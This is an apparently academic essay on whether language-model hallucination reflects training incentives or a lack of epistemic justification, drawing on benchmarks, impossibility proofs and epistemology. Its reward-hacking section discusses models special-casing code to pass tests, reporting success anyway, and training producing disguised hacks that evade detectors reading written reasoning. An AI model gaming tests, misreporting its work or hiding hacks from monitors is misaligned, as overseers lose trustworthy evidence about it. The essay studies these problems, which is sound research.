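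In the model rewarded only for correctness, the probabilities of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time on HotpotQA, even though its stated confidence was no better than chance. The new reward seems to have taught the model to put into words what its probabilities already partly reflected. DeVilling's version of the epistemic account predicts this.

A calibration error of 0.21 on the other tests is still large. In a similar experiment in mathematics, researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

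### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence that models need an outside checker is an experiment on American rivers, reported in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They built a database of 118,047 facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "has mouth" and a place. The Oracle checks every claim in a model's answer against this database and against logical rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim fails, the system abstains.

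| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, unaided | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaided | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unaided | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved passages | 89.5% |
| Retrieval from the database, with the Oracle | 89.1% |

Retrieval alone was as accurate as retrieval with the Oracle. The Oracle contributed by blocking unsupported answers, and Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it let no false answers through and that all its abstentions were appropriate. The second result almost follows from the definitions, because the Oracle abstains when the database doesn't support a claim, and they count an abstention as appropriate under the same condition. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they also describe the perfect abstention score as meaning that every permitted answer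 was correct, which is a different measure.

The comparison with training is even weaker. After Gemma was fine-tuned to abstain, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. Ackermann and Emanuilov call this close to chance, but a model that abstained at random would score the share of questions it ought to decline, not 50%. They also report that Gemma got 8.5% right after being fine-tuned on the entire dataset and tested on 17,725 of what appear to be the same 17,726 questions. That looks more like an unsuccessful training run than a limit on what training can do.

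They ran each condition once, on different numbers of questions, and assumed that the system extracts claims perfectly. A language model had also supplied about 15% of the database's attributes, which they acknowledge may make the test circular. The logical rules caught only half of the claims that violated them.

Even a flawless result would show only that checking helps. Newspapers employ fact-checkers, and the errors they catch don't show that the reporters know nothing. Claude answered 42% of the river questions without help, and the Oracle can't distinguish knowledge from luck in those answers. It also doesn't detect ignorance in the model, since the system would abstain even if Claude gave the correct length of a river that was missing from the database. To support the claim that training can't teach dependable abstention, Ackermann and Emanuilov would need a well-trained model that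 still failed to learn it.

### Models that can search the web

A river database covers a small, closed subject. For open subjects, the nearest equivalent is web search, and results suggest that access to sources isn't enough. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite sources, and an automated judge checked their claims against the full text of those sources.

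| Model | Hallucination rate without search | Hallucination rate with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search didn't always help. With it, Claude's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

On questions about research papers, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of its claims. This is close to the prediction by Hicks and colleagues that access to databases would make a chatbot more convincing without stopping it from fabricating. The unsupported claims may have a partly practical cause, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

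The benchmark also counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. In a sample of roughly 120 claims, the judge agreed with human readers about 88% of the time on whether a source supported the text.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made up answers more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. This explanation fits the circuit Anthropic found in Claude, in which recognising a name suppresses the default refusal.

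### Accuracy and abstention in October 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that separates how much a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns 0, scaled so that the best possible score is 100. The hallucination rate on this benchmark is

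wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score is 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. That is roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude but made less than a quarter as many errors, because it usually declined when it didn't know.

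Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score isn't among the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A low rate alone isn't an achievement, because even a very small model can have one. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, judging by its name.

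Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) initially found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was 4.8. The best score is now 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Some models have clearly become more selective about when they abstain, but we can't tell from these scores which changes in training were responsible, or how much of the improvement came from knowing more.

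### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible to eliminate hallucination by changing training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives several proofs, one of which uses diagonalisation. This proof lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then defines the "true" answer to each question sᵢ as something other than model hᵢ's answer. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

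The proof is valid, but the truth in it is an artificial function constructed to differ from the models' answers. It shows that for any such list of models, some possible set of correct answers would make every model wrong at least once. It doesn't show that the real facts about rivers or birthdays do so. It also counts any answer other than the chosen one as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

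A stronger-sounding result, that each model hallucinates on infinitely many questions, has an error in its printed proof. The proof assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model still gets only one question. Assigning infinitely many questions to every model would fix this, but the objections to the simpler proof would still apply.

Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on it, someone could list those mistakes with their corrections, check the list first and use the model for everything else. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

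The conclusion follows only because the model must answer 0 or 1 and may not abstain. A program that may abstain could run the code it is asked about for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the code stops by then, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a false answer.

OpenAI makes the same reply more generally, arguing that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could determine. Abstaining doesn't necessarily require a large model. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can say so, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

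The reply refutes the argument from these proofs that models must state falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a useful model can recognise every case in which it should abstain. The proofs are even less help to Ackermann and Emanuilov, who cite such work to support their claim about transformers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that its results don't depend on the architecture, and a limit that applies to every computer program can't identify something that transformers in particular lack.

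### Repairing the grader or penalising the hack

The two main responses to reward hacking are to repair the grader so that hacks no longer pass, or to keep the grader and add a detector that removes the reward when it detects a hack. The worked example from the discussion of reinforcement learning shows how the results can differ. In that example, an honest attempt passed the tests 30% of the time, a special-cased program passed 90% of the time, and the starting model special-cased in 2% of its attempts.

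Suppose half of those special-cased programs are obvious, with the expected answers in plain view, and half are disguised. The detector catches every obvious one and none of the disguised ones, and a caught hack earns 0. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is unchanged (β = 0.2). The best possible results of training are as follows.

| Response | Honest | Obvious hacks | Disguised hacks |
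|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| No response | 71% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Detector | 83% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Grader repaired so that neither hack passes | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About 17% of attempts would still be hacks, nearly all of them disguised, but a developer who looked only at the detector's reports would see hacking fall from 14.5% of attempts to 0.2%. If the detector works by reading the model's written reasoning, the same training favours hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. The developer could then lose some of the best evidence about whether the model knows that it is cheating.

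Repairing the grader works better than detecting hacks when the grader can test what the designers want. Programs that rely on stored answers fail on new test inputs, even if the answers are well disguised. Repair can also make honest attempts more rewarding. If correcting unfair tests raised the honest pass rate from 30% to 50%, special-casing would level off at 13% instead of 29%, even if nobody detected any hacks. But no developer can write a complete test for a useful essay or a well-designed program, and if a repair misses a loophole, training can still reinforce its use. In those cases a detector may be the only practical option.

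Kang and colleagues used a reward model to score the accuracy of long answers when training language models, but it made mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. If it scored unfamiliar claims too highly, training rewarded invention. Scores that were too low did less harm. So they trained "conservative" reward models that avoid overrating claims about unfamiliar subjects. Language models trained with these wrote more reliably factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

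Developers can also change the instructions. Stating the goal helped in one of Çağatan and Zhao's text games. Anthropic's inoculation prompts prevented broader misconduct but did not stop the hacking.

### Which results separate the accounts

The results of most of these changes fit both accounts. Both predict that reward hacking will fall when the grader improves. On the epistemic account, this is because a better grader favours programs that work for the right reasons. Both can also explain why the Licensing Oracle blocks false answers, and why models do badly on obscure facts even when they can search.

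Results on which answers a model doubts help separate the two explanations. Kang and colleagues' model learned to abstain selectively only when the "I don't know" labels matched what it had failed to learn in pretraining. The confidence reward improved a model's ability to rank its own answers on six tests outside its training, without a checker when it answered. On the strong epistemic account, training can't do this, so its defenders have to treat these signals as too crude to count and specify how accurate a signal would have to be.

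Weaker versions of the epistemic account fit these results better than stronger ones. DeVilling, who proposed one, predicted that different rewards would make a model's wording better match how well its claims are supported. The results are also compatible with the claim that models are indifferent to truth, and Fan and colleagues' finding that models misreport the sources they cite gives that claim some support.

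Researchers could test the strong version more sharply by combining two of these designs. They could train one model to abstain on questions it gets wrong and another to abstain equally often but at random, then test both without search on subjects absent from that training. The questions should include obscure facts about famous people, so that recognising a name isn't enough to tell the model whether it can answer.

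## Whether a training explanation rules out a lack of justification

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a woman who appears nowhere in its training data, and it answers "14 March". Training can fully explain this answer. Pretraining never supplied the date, post-training favoured a definite answer, and sampling picked one. Nothing in this history gives the model better grounds for 14 March than for 15 March, so the training also explains why the answer lacks justification.

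The two accounts are compatible here because training can explain how a model came to give an answer that lacks justification, just as a poor diet can explain how a patient became anaemic.

Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"* describes hallucination in terms of both training and justification. If we treat training data as the justification for a model's predictions, hallucinations are predictions that the data doesn't justify. Šekrst uses the notation of justification logic, where t:F means that t is a justification for F. An invented birthday is a statement F for which the data contains no suitable t. Models also learn from fake news and social media, so Šekrst warns against adding the axiom t:F → F, which would make every justified statement true.

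However, a justification somewhere in the training data isn't enough to make a model's belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who has good reason to believe two things that together imply a third, but believes the third through wishful thinking. That belief is unjustified even though he had grounds for it. For a reliabilist, justification depends on how a belief came about, so a model's training history is evidence about whether its beliefs are justified. It would count in the model's favour if the model gave a date because a document contained it, and against the model if it would have given that date without the document. On some other theories, justification depends only on the believer's present state, and the history matters only as evidence of that state.

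We also can't infer that a model lacks knowledge merely because training produced its answer. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes this inference in a prompt used to put pressure on models, in which the user says that the model doesn't know a claim and outputs it only because it appears in the training data. But a schoolchild may believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany only because she read it in her atlas. To discredit her belief, someone would have to show that the atlas is a poor guide to capitals.

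In another prompt, the user argues that the data may be wrong and the model can't check it, so the model should treat all claims as equally uncertain. This doesn't follow either, because some claims can be more likely to be wrong than others even if any of them could be wrong. Models can also do some checking, such as comparing two independent answers to a question. This is better than the method used by Roxanne, a driver in the Stanford entry who "confirms" that her fuel gauge is accurate by reading the gauge and believing it. The two answers can disagree, but Roxanne's method could never show that the gauge is wrong.

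The accounts conflict when their defenders make stronger claims. Ackermann and Emanuilov disagree with OpenAI about whether rewards can teach models to abstain dependably. Some defenders of the epistemic account also hold that none of a model's answers are justified, while the explanation from rare facts leaves room for justified answers about common facts. Which view is right on this second point depends on what justification requires.

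### Four theories and four cases

The first theory is process reliabilism, the usual form of reliabilism. According to the Stanford entry, the theory is vague about what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true, but the share must be well above half. A second theory requires that a belief be safe from easy error, meaning that if someone were to hold it, it would be true. Philosophers usually propose safety as a condition for knowledge rather than justification, but it addresses the same worry about lucky guesses.

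On the evidence theory, a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Virtue theories require the believer to get things right through intellectual ability. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares this to an archer who hits the target through skill rather than because a gust of wind corrected a bad shot. A stricter version, associated with Zagzebski, also requires the believer to be motivated by a desire for truth.

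To apply these theories, suppose for now that a model's answer expresses something like a belief. In the first case, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model, which was trained on thousands of documents containing this fact, answers "Berlin".

The second and third cases concern a birthday that appeared once in the training data. That single appearance left only a weak trace, so the model gives the true date a probability of 10%, and it is right about one time in ten on similar questions. In the second case, sampling happens to pick the true date. In the third, it picks a wrong one. (If the document had fixed the model's answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' memorising model, a correct answer wouldn't have been luck.)

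In the fourth case, the model writes a special-cased function for identifying prime numbers. It runs the tests, they pass, and it reports that the function works.

| Case | Reliable process | Safety | Evidence | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Justified | Safe | Justified if stored information counts as evidence | Shows ability, but a desire for truth is doubtful |
| Birthday, right by luck | Unjustified | Unsafe | Too weak for a flat statement | Success isn't due to ability |
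| Birthday, wrong | Unjustified | Unsafe | Too weak for a flat statement | No success |
| "The function works" | Unjustified if the process includes copying the expected answers | Unsafe | Unjustified, because the code undermines the test result | No success |

The two birthday answers are equally badly justified, which supports part of the epistemic account. The model had the same grounds for both dates, and a date being correct didn't improve the grounds for it. The answer about the capital is different, although some of the judgments about it are conditional.

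The evidence theory doesn't settle whether a model's answer about the capital is justified, because it is unclear what evidence a model has. On a narrow view, it has only what is in the prompt, which is where Kim and colleagues put the evidence in their experiments. A model that answers "Berlin" to a question with no supporting text would then have no evidence. But most adults would fail the same standard, because they have forgotten where they learned the answer.

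If information stored in the network also counts as support, the model has some support even for the birthday that appeared only once in its training data. The stored information raises the probability of the true date from 1 in 365 to 1 in 10. That could justify saying that this date is more likely than the others, but not stating it as a fact. The model lacks grounds for making so strong a claim, which is close to DeVilling's complaint about confident wording.

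The theories would also disagree about a popular misconception. If thousands of documents repeat a falsehood, a model may have as much stored support for it as for Berlin. On a broad version of the evidence theory, the false statement might then be justified, like the verdict of the judge who convicted the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Some hallucinations may therefore be justified.

The claim about the function lacks justification for a different reason. The model has the passed tests as evidence, but it also has the code, which contains a list of stored answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice sees a vase that looks red, then a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lights. Her belief that it is red is no longer justified, even though she formed it in a reliable way. The stored answers should likewise stop the model from treating the passed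 tests as proof. A reviewer who received only the test results might be justified in making the same false claim.

Whether an answer is safe also depends on how developers run the model. Suppose the model gives this woman's true birthday a probability of 10% and every other date less than 1%, and the developers make it always choose the most likely answer. It will then give her birthday correctly every time someone asks in the same words. But across everyone whose birthday appeared once in the data, its top choice might still be right only one time in ten. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations close to the actual one, from global reliability, which concerns a process across many uses. The birthday answer looks locally reliable but globally unreliable. A defender of safety could reply that the nearby situations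 include ones with slightly different questions or training data, in which the model might well have given another date.

### Whether one process means one verdict

Defenders of the same-process argument infer that a model's true statements lack grounds because its false ones do. This inference holds for the two birthday answers, but to extend it to the Berlin example, they must also assume that everything a process produces is equally justified.

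Conee and Feldman, who reject reliabilism, give an example in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that makes this assumption hard to accept. They point out that a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. If someone glanced outside and announced that the tree had 4,127 leaves, we would doubt the number without doubting that she knew the tree was there. Similarly, a language model may lack justification for what it says about rare birthdays but have it for what it says about capitals.

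Recall and guessing may be different processes inside the model. Fierro and colleagues discuss them as separate mechanisms, and Ferrando and colleagues found different features active on known and unknown names. However, the reply to the same-process argument doesn't depend on there being two mechanisms, because a single process, such as glancing, can justify some beliefs and not others.

The example of a student in an exam shows why the argument can still seem persuasive. Suppose he remembers the answers to 40 of 50 questions and guesses the other ten, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. On average he gets 42 right. He writes every answer with no sign of doubt, so an examiner with no other information should treat each one as 84% likely to be correct. The student can judge each answer better because he knows which ten he guessed. His wrong guesses don't make his remembered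 answers unjustified, but they give the examiner less reason to trust any particular answer.

Much of the epistemic account's appeal may come from the user's position. If a chatbot gives the answer "Berlin" and an invented birthday in the same tone, the user has no way to tell them apart, whatever is happening inside the network. The user may lack justification for believing either answer without checking, even if a reliabilist would say the model is justified about Berlin.

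The comparison with the student is also imperfect, because he can tell his memories from his guesses, and models can do this only partly. If all 50 answers felt alike to him, a reliabilist could still count the remembered ones as justified. An internalist would be less willing to do so, since the student would be aware of no reason to trust them more than his guesses. The experiments on abstention and stated confidence therefore matter more to an internalist than to a reliabilist.

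### How finely to describe the process

A defender of the epistemic account can reply that reliabilists have chosen a convenient description of the process. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of 500 questions about well-known facts and 10% of 500 questions about obscure ones, or 54% overall. The answer "Berlin" is justified if the relevant process is "answering questions about well-known facts", but if it is "answering factual questions", even that answer comes from a process that is wrong almost half the time.

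Philosophers call this the generality problem. In Conee and Feldman's main example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. We can say she formed the belief by seeing, by identifying a tree, by judging from the shape of a leaf, or in countless other ways, and each description picks out a type of process with a different success rate. Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for choosing among these descriptions. They say that picking whichever one gives the verdict we wanted is no better than explaining a horse race by saying that the "suitable type" of horse wins. The rule also can't mention good evidence, because reliabilism is supposed to explain justification in other terms. They consider the prospects for finding such a rule "worse than bleak".

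Reliabilists have continued to propose rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Beebe suggests starting with a broad type of information-processing procedure and narrowing it until further division would make no statistical difference. In the example with 1,000 questions, separating well-known facts from obscure ones makes a large difference, so the overall rate of 54% is the wrong one to use. But Dutant and Olsson object that this narrowing may go too far. Dividing the obscure answers into true and false ones would also make a statistical difference, and the lucky birthday would then come from a process that is always right.

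Jack Lyons avoids at least the crudest version of this problem by counting only factors that affect the processing itself in a lawful way. Lighting is one such factor in human vision, and the obvious candidate in a language model is the strength of whatever trace a fact left in the network. The truth of the answer wouldn't count, because it doesn't affect how the model produces the answer. Researchers can approximate the strength of the trace, for example by measuring how often a model repeats an answer.

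Another approach classifies processes the way ordinary people do. They would probably say that Smith saw the tree, without mentioning the weather or the species. Their description of a chatbot is harder to predict. One person might say that it remembered the capital and made up the birthday, while another might say that it predicted the next word both times. The same-process argument will seem much stronger to the second person.

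Juan Comesaña argues that evidentialists face a problem similar to the generality problem for reliabilists, because they have to explain what it takes for a belief to be based on evidence. Kallay and Gehrman need such an explanation too, because their argument depends on distinguishing an answer based on a text from one that the text merely caused.

These disputes weaken any argument that relies on a single description of text generation to judge every answer. They don't settle how often a model must be right for its answers to be justified, or how to classify a fact that appeared five times in the training data. Justification comes in degrees, and a model's support for its answers may decrease gradually from the Berlin example to the birthday that appeared only once in the training data.

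### Failures of belief and failures of aim

Reward hacking also differs from hallucination in that it can reflect what a model is trying to do rather than a lack of knowledge. A chess coach who deliberately loses to a nervous pupil may know the best move each time, so her bad moves don't measure her skill. A model that games a test may likewise know the right answer, or know that its program doesn't do what the user wanted, as some models' written reasoning indicates.

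Submitting a special-cased program doesn't by itself express a belief that needs justification, because a program isn't true or false. The model's report about the program is more likely to express one. If the model has concluded that the function works, that conclusion is badly justified. If it has recognised the hack and reports success anyway, the report is misleading, but the model's view of its own work may be accurate and well supported. In that case, the defect is in what training has led the model to aim for.

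A reward hack can still be weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Suppose models that understand a task hack it 20% of the time, and models that don't understand it hack it 30% of the time. If we start out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, seeing one hack should raise our probability that the model doesn't understand the task from 50% to 60%. The evidence would be stronger if models that understand the task rarely hacked it. But the hacking that Zhong and colleagues found was on impossible tasks, which a model couldn't pass honestly even if it understood them perfectly.

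Some hallucinations may also occur because the model was trained toward the wrong goal. A model may state a date without hedging because training rewarded definite answers, even though it has a usable signal that it is guessing. It then resembles the model that reports success after a hack, but the date is still unjustified.

### Whether models have beliefs to justify

The discussion so far assumes that models have something like beliefs. Fierro and colleagues applied five definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that current models don't know things and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. The two professions defined knowledge differently, so they may have disagreed partly about what the question meant.

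A theory described in the Stanford entry may also explain the split. On this theory, people judge a belief by comparing the process behind it with mental lists of good processes, such as remembering, and bad ones, such as guessing. Next-token prediction is unlikely to be on most people's lists, so they have to decide which familiar process it most resembles.

*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024) is one of the firmest denials that language models have knowledge. It is a reply to Yildirim and Paul, who proposed that the models have "instrumental knowledge" of tasks and possibly some knowledge of the world. Goddu et al. compare language models to maps and abacuses. People use a map to find their way home, but the map doesn't know the way, because it is a tool and has no destination of its own.

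Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction could lead to understanding causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without realising that they come from a traffic light outside. They think people learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. This argument may apply less well to models trained by reinforcement learning, because those models' outputs affect the scores they receive, and some models change their behaviour when they learn that a grader rewards something else. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the tasks and scores still belong to the developers, and that a model isn't an agent with tasks of its own.

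Their view supports the conclusion of the epistemic account, but if they are right, failures such as hallucinations are not evidence for it. They write that models lack knowledge "not because they are ignorant, but because they are models". A map knows nothing, however accurate it is, and by the same reasoning a chatbot that never made mistakes would know nothing either.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, give a different reason for doubting that some models have beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states can represent the world, but argue that representing something isn't the same as believing it. A belief is mistaken if it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one. Pretraining selects a network's states for predicting text, so a false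 representation that helped with prediction would still be doing what it was selected to do. On this argument, a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately.

Post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects the model's states partly for truth, and some of those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues therefore allow that chatbots may have beliefs that their pretrained models lacked. They distinguish being irrational (breaking norms that apply to you) from being arational (not being subject to those norms at all, like a toaster). On their view, a birthday invented by a purely pretrained model would be like a toaster's failure, while the same birthday from a chatbot trained for truthfulness could be a defective belief.

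This makes training more than a rival explanation, because it helps determine whether there is a belief to assess. But raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, and it is unclear how much of the reward has to depend on truth. Human evolution raises another problem for the argument, since it presumably favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If people have beliefs anyway, what a process selects for may not determine what the resulting states are supposed to do.

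Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have a more limited kind of knowledge, tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who himself denied that neural networks could have it. One of Davies's conditions is, roughly, that the same internal state produce a whole pattern of related responses. For example, a single stored state might produce a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the capital of France. If Budding is right, such an answer comes from a state that also produces related answers, which may not be true of a one-off invention. Tacit knowledge of this kind doesn't require justification, though, so a model that has it has more than a lucky string of words but may still lack justified beliefs.

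One can also assess a model's reliability without deciding whether it has beliefs. *Chinese Chat Room* applies reliabilism to hallucination without attributing mental states to models. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (Thalmann 2026) considers two substitutes for justified belief. The internalist substitute is calibrated degrees of confidence supported by checks on the evidence. On the externalist one, a network's outputs are warranted only if the people using it have sound indications that it is reliable.

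Thalmann concludes that a neural network is best seen as an instrument, and that the knowledge belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it. On this view, a hospital that had tested a model only on common drug doses could be justified in relying on it for those doses but not for rare ones.
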